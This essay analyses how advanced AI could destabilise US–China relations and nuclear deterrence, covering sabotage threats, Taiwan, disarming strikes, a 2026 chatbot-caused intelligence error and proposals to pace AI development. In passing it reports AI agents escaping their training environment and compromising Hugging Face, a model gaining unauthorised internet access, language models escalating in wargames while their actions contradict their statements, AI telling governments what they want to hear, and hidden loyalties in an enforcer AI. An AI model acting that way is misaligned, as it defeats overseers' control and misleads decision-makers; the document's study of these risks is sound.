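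Even effective sabotage might not deter states from pursuing superintelligence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose superintelligence would be worth ten times as much to a state as the resources it would lose in a failed attempt. The state would do better to try unless sabotage had more than a 91% chance of stopping it. If superintelligence were worth a hundred times as much, the figure would be 99%.

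Abecassis notes that states could deter rivals more strongly by threatening to destroy other things as well, but this would bring them closer to ordinary war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even if a rival went ahead. The rival would have to spend more on defence and might choose slower, less dangerous methods. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would at least know its intentions. These benefits are real, but they would slow a race rather than prevent one.

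### Would sabotage lead to war?

Wildeford and Delaney worry most about escalation. In 2018 the US government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat of sabotage would not be credible. Nobody knows how far the conflict would spread if they did attack.

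In the worked example, sabotage makes sense only if the risk of escalation is small. Suppose a state would lose 100 in a nuclear war, ten times the value of the whole prize. If sabotage has a 1% chance of starting one, the expected loss is 1, well below the limit of 4. At 5%, the expected loss is 5, and the state should hold back even if sabotage would be as decisive as winning an ordinary war. Leaders have no reliable way to tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk, so they could easily attack when they shouldn't.

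Rehman and his co-authors also fear that a state with poor intelligence would strike too early, and they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and stopping it is self-defence. They say the dangers of bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs come from the race to superintelligence, not from their proposal.

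Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states would be tempted to attack even without MAIM. But as Wildeford and Delaney note, most people now see training an AI as normal and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect and want these attitudes to change. If they did, states might use sabotage more often, including against projects that posed no great danger.

Wildeford and Delaney describe another option, in which the United States protects its data centres, hides its progress and threatens massive retaliation against anyone who attacks the centres. They admit that this is risky, and the bargaining model suggests one reason why. If China could disrupt American AI today but not next year, its power would be about to fall suddenly, giving it a reason to act before the defences were ready. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see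 as a drastic escalation.

Abecassis would rather draw the red line much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips. These are easier to see than progress in software, and there would be more time to respond. An earlier line would also make the shift in power from any single violation smaller, so states would have less reason to fight over it. But people would have to wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

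Theft might be the least violent form of sabotage, since it destroys nothing. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM argues that stealing a rival's model would work much like damaging it, because both would narrow the gap between the two countries. But theft would also give a dangerous system to another government, which might lose control of it.

### Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. China claims Taiwan, and the United States is deliberately unclear about whether it would fight to defend the island. Taiwan also makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which the leading American AI companies need.

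Fearon's work helps to explain why states often fight over territory that is itself a source of power instead of compromising. Giving up some of it makes the next demand harder to refuse. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there. Powell shows that such a bargain is most likely to fail when a single concession would suddenly make one side much stronger. Giving up control over much of the supply of advanced chips could be such a concession.

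China would not necessarily gain those chips by invading. The factories depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers, and fighting could destroy them. But China might be able to weaken the United States without capturing the factories, by blockading the chip supply. This would hurt American AI more than Chinese AI, because the United States gets far more of the world's AI chips, and it would not require an attack on American soil.

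A blockade would be a slow form of sabotage, because companies could keep using the chips they already had. But the leading companies' computing power has been growing three- to fourfold a year, so a year without new chips would leave them with a quarter to a third of what they had expected. That would seriously set back a project that depended on building more data centres, but the blockade might take effect too late to stop an intelligence explosion driven by better software.

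A war over Taiwan would be enormously expensive even if neither side used nuclear weapons. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that it would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. China would also lose much of its trade. AI alone therefore seems unlikely to make China attack, but it could add to the reasons its leaders already have and make both sides less willing to back down in a crisis.

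Building chip factories outside Taiwan would make the United States less dependent on the island and reduce what China could gain by cutting off supplies. But during the move, China might expect its leverage to disappear within a few years, and Taiwan might fear that Washington would have less reason to defend it. A slow, predictable move would be safer than a sudden one, because a loss of power is less likely to cause a war when it is spread over ten years than when it happens in one.

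## Nuclear deterrence, faster crises and war by mistake

A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack and still retaliate. Nuclear powers protect this capability by keeping weapons in submarines, on trucks that change position, and in hardened silos. Second-strike capability is the main reason a preventive war over AI looks unlikely, since an attacker that could destroy all of its rival's weapons would have far less to lose. Goldstein and Salib consider it central to the superpowers' success in avoiding total war (*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, 2025). Each knew that if it attacked, the other could still destroy it.

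James Fearon thinks superintelligence would leave nuclear deterrence largely intact. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The stronger side in a great-power war used to be able to win even if it cared less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, so the side that cares more may win. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

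If Fearon is right, a country whose economy grew tenfold in a decade still couldn't conquer a nuclear-armed rival. That would remove much of the military reason to race for superintelligence, or to attack anyone close to it. AI would change this only if it made possible a strike that destroyed all the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

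Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and absorbs light, so searchers mostly have to listen, and modern missile submarines are very quiet. A submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within about 155,000 square kilometres, an area larger than England, a day after a navy loses track of it. AI could pick out faint signals in recordings from thousands of cheap underwater sensors, but somebody would have to build the sensors, spread them across the oceans and keep them working.

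Trucks that carry missiles are easier to see, but they can hide in tunnels and forests. A truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour can be 25 kilometres away by the time a missile with a half-hour flight lands. An attacker would have to watch every truck continuously and redirect its weapons in flight.

The attacker also needs to destroy almost everything, because a single surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

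| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all of 10 | All of 50 | All of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

These figures hold only if each attempt succeeds or fails independently. A breakthrough that exposed every submarine at once would make complete success more likely than the table shows, and a single software fault could make the whole attack fail.

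Fearon argues that a leader could never be confident the attack would succeed. It would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably say which row of the table applied. The defender could also make the attack harder to plan by adding decoys or choosing patrol routes by coin toss, which even a superintelligence could not predict without information the attacker doesn't have. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could even put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

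Fearon relies partly on Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining so many imperfect sensor readings into one reliable picture may be computationally intractable, even for a quantum computer. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because programs often find good approximate answers to problems that are intractable in general, as they do when delivery companies plan routes. But a good approximation might find only most of the submarines, and the attacker needs to find nearly all of them.

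In "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue instead that better accuracy and better sensors are making nuclear forces steadily more vulnerable. They estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80% chance three decades later. Nuclear forces have also become harder to hide, as satellites, drones and undersea sensors multiply and computers process their data faster. They also note that the US Navy could often trail Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, when many people assumed that submarines were safe.

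Arsenal size helps reconcile the two views. The trend Lieber and Press describe is most dangerous for a state with a few dozen weapons, because a much stronger rival might hope to find them. Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike are more convincing when the target has hundreds of weapons on land, at sea and in the air.

### Missile defence

A perfect defence against nuclear attack would also end deterrence, but the physics makes attack easier than defence. A long-range warhead crosses space at about 7 kilometres a second, and light balloons released beside it follow the same path because there is no air to slow them. The defender has only minutes to tell the warhead from the balloons. AI might do this better, but Fearon expects attackers to respond with more decoys and with missiles that change course at random. They could also smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities, or release underwater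 drones near its ports. Russia's worries about American missile defence already seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo.

An imperfect defence is more dangerous when combined with an imperfect first strike. If a state fired 200 warheads at a defence that stopped each one with 90% probability, about 20 would get through. But if a surprise attack had already destroyed all but five of the warheads, there would be a 59% chance that none got through. Fearon discusses the two threats mostly one at a time, which makes deterrence look a little safer than it is. The attacker would still be accepting a 41% chance of losing at least one city, and it couldn't be sure the figure was right.

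### Attacks on command systems

Hackers might disable or take control of the networks that carry launch orders. This threat depends less on factories than the others do, so it could grow as quickly as AI software improves.

The main technical obstacle is the air gap, the isolation of a system from outside networks. Fearon thinks nuclear powers could separate their systems more rigorously and protect the necessary radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. An air gap is not a complete defence, since Stuxnet reached Iran's isolated centrifuges. But disabling communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The target can also prepare for a loss of communications. British missile submarines carry handwritten letters from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if an attack has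 destroyed the government.

Fearon adds that hacking could discourage attacks. A general who suspects that an enemy has hacked the army's own systems has less reason to trust that a complicated operation will work. If both sides had this worry, war would be slightly less likely. But a side that alone could find and remove its enemy's hackers could be tempted to attack before the other side catches up.

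### The cost and timing of countermeasures

Countermeasures that would eventually work might come too late. A new missile submarine takes years to build, and AI might produce several years of progress in a single year. But an attacker also needs time to build sensors, missiles and interceptors, and defenders can do some things quickly, such as changing patrol routes or disconnecting computers. The most worrying case is therefore a sudden improvement in hacking or data analysis that makes existing sensors and missiles much more useful.

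Some countermeasures are themselves dangerous. In the 1960s the United States kept armed bombers in the air to protect them, until crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered radioactive material. Bombs hidden in a rival's cities would be far worse, because a thief, a rebellious officer or a faulty circuit could set one off. Fearon accepts that trying to restore second-strike capability could bring states new risks as well as high costs. So AI might make accidental war more likely even if it leaves deterrence intact.

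### How fear of an attack can cause one

Fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if such a strike isn't possible. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot first because he fears the other is about to shoot, or because he fears the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

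The temptation to strike first depends on how much a state gains by doing so. Suppose a country would lose 100 if its enemy struck first, 60 if it struck first, and nothing if neither struck. It does better to strike once it thinks the chance of an attack is above 60%. If its enemy has secure second-strike forces, striking first might reduce the loss only to 95, and the country should wait unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 95%.

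Fear of an attack can also make an attack more likely. In a simple example, the most nervous leaders would strike if they saw a 20% chance of being attacked, the calmest only if they were certain, and the rest are spread evenly in between. Each government comes to think there is a 30% chance that the other is about to attack for reasons other than fear. An eighth of leaders would strike at 30%, so each government has to raise its estimate to 39% to include the chance that the other attacks out of fear. More leaders would strike at 39%, which raises the estimate to 46%, then 53%, and so on towards certainty. If the first estimate had been 15%, no leader would have struck out of fear, and the estimate would have stayed at 15%.

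Real leaders don't reason through dozens of rounds, and most would find reasons to wait. But the example shows why a small rise in vulnerability can matter so much. It makes the most nervous leaders willing to act at a lower level of danger. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and thinks reciprocal fear during an intense crisis is the greater risk. Rendall and colleagues warn that worries about a first strike, even unjustified ones, could make states quick to attack.

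### False alarms and automatic responses

Secure forces also give leaders time to check a warning, because a government that can retaliate after an attack can wait to see whether any weapons explode. That time matters because surprise attacks are so rare that most alarms will be false, even with a good warning system. If the chance of a real attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and the system gives a false alarm one day in 1,000, an alarm is about 100 times as likely to be false as real. Making false alarms ten times rarer would still leave about ten for every real attack.

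In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered it. With faster weapons or automatic responses, a future officer might not have the few minutes Petrov had to think.

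Miles Brundage, who wrote another chapter of the Perry World House volume, warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another and do serious harm before people understand what is happening. He compares it to the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. An automatic five-second halt in one futures market helped stop the fall. Rival armies have no equivalent of an exchange that could halt them both, so they would have to agree in advance on pauses and ways to communicate.

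Automating nuclear decisions would be the extreme case. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system designed to retaliate if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to give the final order. The system might even have calmed a crisis, because leaders who knew that retaliation was assured had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But a machine that wrongly registered the leaders as dead could have started a nuclear war.

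According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear powers, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every state would keep to this, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. The promises also leave a large gap, because a person can make the final decision and still rely on a false report that an AI system helped to write.

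### The Chinese ship

This seems to have happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. A false intelligence report circulated within the US military, saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship.

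Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays CNN's account that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made the mistake look like ordinary professional work.

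Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

The main facts come from only one news organisation, CNN, which based its story on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately reply to AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026), *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US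 cooperation*, an article in China's state-run Global Times.

One of CNN's sources said that the report had "almost started a war". That is possible but probably an exaggeration. In 1993 American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, and an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious, but there was no war. The 2026 case was more dangerous because a war was already going on nearby and the plan was to board the ship by force. The Yinhe case also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI.

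Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that people worried about rogue AI paid too little attention to an error that happened under direct human supervision. The supervision worked in the end, but only after the analyst and those who circulated the report had missed the error. More such errors seem likely, as the Pentagon plans to give leading AI models to "our three million civilian and military personnel" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*). According to Schuler, military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for checking what those models produce.

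### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how AI systems behave when they make the decisions themselves. In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of eight invented countries. Jensen and colleagues report that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some started arms races, and in rare cases a game ended with a model using nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

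In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was changed knew it was an accident.

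The models' actions often didn't match their statements. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and the taboo on using nuclear weapons did little to restrain the models, though full strategic attacks were rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew. Under high pressure, they at most reduced the level of violence.

Deadlines changed the results considerably. GPT-5.2 won none of its games against the other models without a time limit and 75% with one, while Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. Payne describes one model as passive in open-ended games but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. A model tested without time pressure could therefore look much safer than it would be in a crisis where a state feared it was about to lose its weapons.

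With only 21 games, the exact percentages mean little. The set-up may also have encouraged aggression, since one of the two states had a leader willing to take risks, and every game produced a winner. No real leader has played through these crises, so it's unclear from the games whether people would have done better. Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what they know about human reasoning. Max Lamparth and colleagues made one comparison with people in a 2024 study, and found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

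Jensen and colleagues avoided the problem of small numbers by asking models separate questions instead of having them play games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers. The escalation questions offered five choices, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons.

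The share of escalation answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The study can't show whether this reflects a bias or a reasonable view of what a weak state would do.

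The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, even though only the order of the options changed. A government that tested a model once would therefore know little about what it would recommend in a real crisis. However, the questions were multiple-choice and had no correct answers, so the rates do not predict how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war. The models were also older than the best ones now available.

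### Could AI reduce misperception?

People make terrible mistakes in crises too, because they get tired, angry and attached to their first impressions. Rendall and colleagues set out the hopeful view that AI might be less prone to these weaknesses. If wars often start because of misjudgements of strength or intention, this could prevent some of them.

They also give reasons for doubt. AI systems learn partly from human writing and can absorb its biases. They may overlook things that people grasp intuitively, and an enemy may find ways to manipulate them. Both sides could receive extensive AI-generated analysis and still disagree about who was stronger, especially if each system had learned to give its own government the answers that government wanted.

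A second AI system could check the first one's work. If a chatbot makes a serious mistake in one report out of 100, and the checker misses one mistake in ten, only one report in 1,000 would contain an undetected mistake. But this works only if the two systems fail for different reasons. A copy of the same chatbot might misread the ship's manifest in the same way.

AI could make reports more accurate on average and still increase the number of false ones, if analysts used it to write more reports. Analysts who write 1,000 reports a month with a 2% error rate produce 20 wrong ones. If AI lets them write 10,000 with a 0.5% error rate, they produce 50. Officials would also have a tenth as much time to check each report. Analysts could avoid both problems by using AI only to improve the reports they already write.

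## Slowing development and agreeing limits

Most of the dangers described so far get worse as progress speeds up. A three-month lead becomes large, power shifts too suddenly for rivals to bargain over it, and leaders have less time to check whether a warning is real. Slower progress would ease these problems, but only if the leading developers slowed down together and rival governments could verify each other's compliance. People would also have to use the extra time well, for instance by doing safety research or protecting nuclear command systems.

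In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. He thinks halting development is infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first.

### How a waiting period would work

One kind of speed limit is a waiting period, during which a company may not use its newest model to help build the next one. Amodei wants a law that sets this at 60 to 90 days, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. A waiting period lengthens the generation time, which largely determines how fast self-improvement can go. If each round of improvement doubles capability, the effect depends on how long a round would otherwise take:

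| Waiting period | Yearly growth if a round otherwise takes 1 month | If it otherwise takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096-fold | 4-fold |
| 14 days | About 300-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 60 days | 16-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 90 days | 8-fold | 2.5-fold |

The same rule would therefore cause little delay while progress was slow and prevent most of an explosion if one began. It would also make small leads less valuable. If a 90-day wait lengthened each doubling from one month to four for both developers, the advantage from a three-month lead would fall from 8-fold to 1.7-fold.

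These figures probably overstate the benefit. During the wait, the company could keep doing research with its previous model and save the results for one larger step. If each round quadrupled capability instead of doubling it, capability would grow 64-fold a year with a 90-day wait. A company could also divide a big improvement into many small ones, none of which looked like a significant advance. To prevent both, a regulator would have to measure how much better each model was.

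### What to measure

Computing power is the easiest thing to measure, since a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. But if software efficiency triples every year, a developer who stays under a fixed limit on computing power can do the equivalent of a run 27 times larger after three years. A regulator would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year to hold capability steady.

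In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a measure, perplexity, that includes gains in efficiency. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, so a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between eight equally likely options. OpenAI published its scores even though they show competitors how much progress it has made.

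Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports the idea but points out that the scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides up text, so companies' scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also reflects only pretraining. By this measure GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Regulators would probably have to combine perplexity with measures of computing power and direct tests of what models can do.

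### The calls to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. According to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026), the company wanted AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors.

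Employees of the leading companies took up the idea on 28 July in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, arguing that no company or country wanted to do so alone. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* notes that they did not call for an immediate slowdown.

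On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed one (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China while keeping export controls. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen write that by the end of November there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

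Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's summary, lists its other main parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- The government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run.
- Evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees.
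- Models could not pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

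### What the companies have done

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Its agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. The company says this had "a real competitive cost".

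Both pauses were short responses to accidents. They show that a leading company can stop, but they are little evidence of whether it would stop for months when nothing had gone wrong. Partial limits can also shift work to other models. After OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, work on other models soon took up most of the computing power this freed.

As a precaution, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, though safety and security staff may use it at once. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the pretraining delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security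 issues in its own systems.

Häggström (2026), a mathematical statistician and critic of the AI race, considers Anthropic's pledged 14-day wait absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If a dangerous level of capability is six generations of models away once full self-improvement begins, as Häggström supposes, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 90 days would add almost a year and a half. In the example with monthly doublings, a 14-day wait still allows 300-fold growth a year, so the pledge is useful mainly as a trial of the method. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

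### Would the rules protect the public or the companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they regulate. He argues that large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earned $50 billion and 10% for one that earned $500 million.

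The objection is fair against rules that cover every model, and Sacks worries in particular about the many small custom models that businesses use. But Amodei's rules would apply only near the frontier, where developers already spend billions. His rules could still make it harder for a new company to reach the frontier, and limiting how fast everyone can develop AI would help whoever was ahead stay ahead.

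Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts the companies but draws the opposite conclusion. Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed to slow it, and that the company still went ahead with selling shares to the public. Amodei compares outside evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties. The companies' self-interest is therefore a reason for someone else to write and enforce the rules, but not much of a reason to have no rules.

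The US government has the power to slow AI development but may lack the political will. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). Trump has warned that tighter rules could give China an edge, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*, and Sacks told CBS that safety was up to the developers and that the fears were "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, Parekh notes, but Trump could still veto a bill.

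### How rivals could check on each other

An agreement between the United States and China would cover about four fifths of the world's AI computing power, going by the chips sold since 2022. Neither country would keep to it for long if it thought the other was cheating. Researchers have proposed ways to check compliance, mostly by monitoring chips, which are much easier to find than ideas.

1. **Count the chips.** Very few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip's serial number as it left the factory and track later sales.
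2. **Find the data centres.** A site with 100,000 leading chips uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity. Satellites can see its power lines and cooling equipment.
3. **Inspect them.** Inspectors would compare the chips on site with the register. They wouldn't have to check every chip. If 1% were missing or had been swapped, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those.
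4. **Check what the chips are doing.** In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would rerun small parts of it to see whether they produced the same fingerprints. This could reveal a forbidden run without making the model public.

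Each step has gaps. The register would miss chips made before it began or in a secret factory, and smugglers are already active. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites, or disguise it as ordinary use of a model, since reinforcement learning consists largely of running a model and scoring its answers.

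Software research is the hardest part to check, because inspectors can't count ideas and a better training method fits on a memory stick. This matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose a country hides 5% of its chips. If software efficiency triples every year, after 2.7 years those chips can do as much as the country's whole stock could at the start. If efficiency doubles every month, that takes a little over four months. Inspections that would be good enough at today's pace could therefore fail during an intelligence explosion, which is a reason to agree on limits before one begins.

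Inspections can also reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the access needed to detect cheating often exposes secrets that would help a rival win a war. An inspector who can examine a training run might steal the model, and a map of every data centre would help a saboteur.

### What happened to earlier arms limits

Cold War treaties suggest that the choice of what to limit matters a great deal. The 1963 test ban prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In 1972 the two countries froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but then put more warheads on each missile. A treaty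 that limited chips but not software could fail in the same way, because developers could keep improving their software.

Without inspections, countries could cheat on a huge scale. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Inspections did not always prevent cheating either. Before 1991, Iraq did some of its secret nuclear work at Tuwaitha, a site that international inspectors visited regularly.

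The best precedent for agreed limits is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. An agreement that lasted 32 years would more than cover a short transition to superintelligence. But the treaty took six years to negotiate, which could be longer than the transition, and neither side was giving up a weapon that might have let it dominate the other.

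### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. When President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They held the dialogue in November. A summit in Shenzhen then produced a statement on the role of humans in military decisions.

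The incident channel may be the most useful of these steps in the short run. If the US military had boarded the Chinese ship in the spring because of a chatbot's mistake, explaining the error quickly might have helped to prevent retaliation. But a channel works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

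A dialogue, a hotline and a summit statement do not require either country to slow down, and they come with no inspectors or penalties. The White House accord and the companies' own waiting periods also lack inspectors and penalties, and the companies can drop them at any time. The binding rules are national. American export controls restrict which chips and models companies may sell abroad, and a California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither limits how fast a company may improve its models.

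Talks without binding results can still make a later treaty easier to reach, because officials learn whom to call and what the other side fears. Proposals for stronger measures include one by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis has endorsed it.

### Could AI make promises enforceable?

In the earlier example of two states dividing an oil field's revenue, war broke out because the rising state could not commit to future payments. Suppose something could enforce a promise of half the revenue every year. That promise would be worth 5 to the declining state today, while fighting is worth 5 − *c*, so the declining state would have no reason to attack.

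However, the enforcement would have to be very reliable. Suppose the declining state would get nothing once the promise was broken. If a war would cost it 1, half the revenue is enough only if the promise has at least a 97% chance of being kept each year. If a war would cost it 3, an 83% chance is enough.

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes that rival states jointly build an AI to enforce their agreements. Such an enforcer would be hard to set up. The two states would first have to turn their agreement into instructions precise enough to cover unforeseen cases. Each would then need to be sure that the other had not built a secret loyalty into the system, and that the system would not develop aims of its own. METR was not confident that it could detect such problems in Anthropic's models even with the company's help, and a hostile government would have more reason to hide them. Finally, both states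 would have to give the system enough power to defeat either of them. The handover would itself be a sudden shift in power, and one side might back out halfway.

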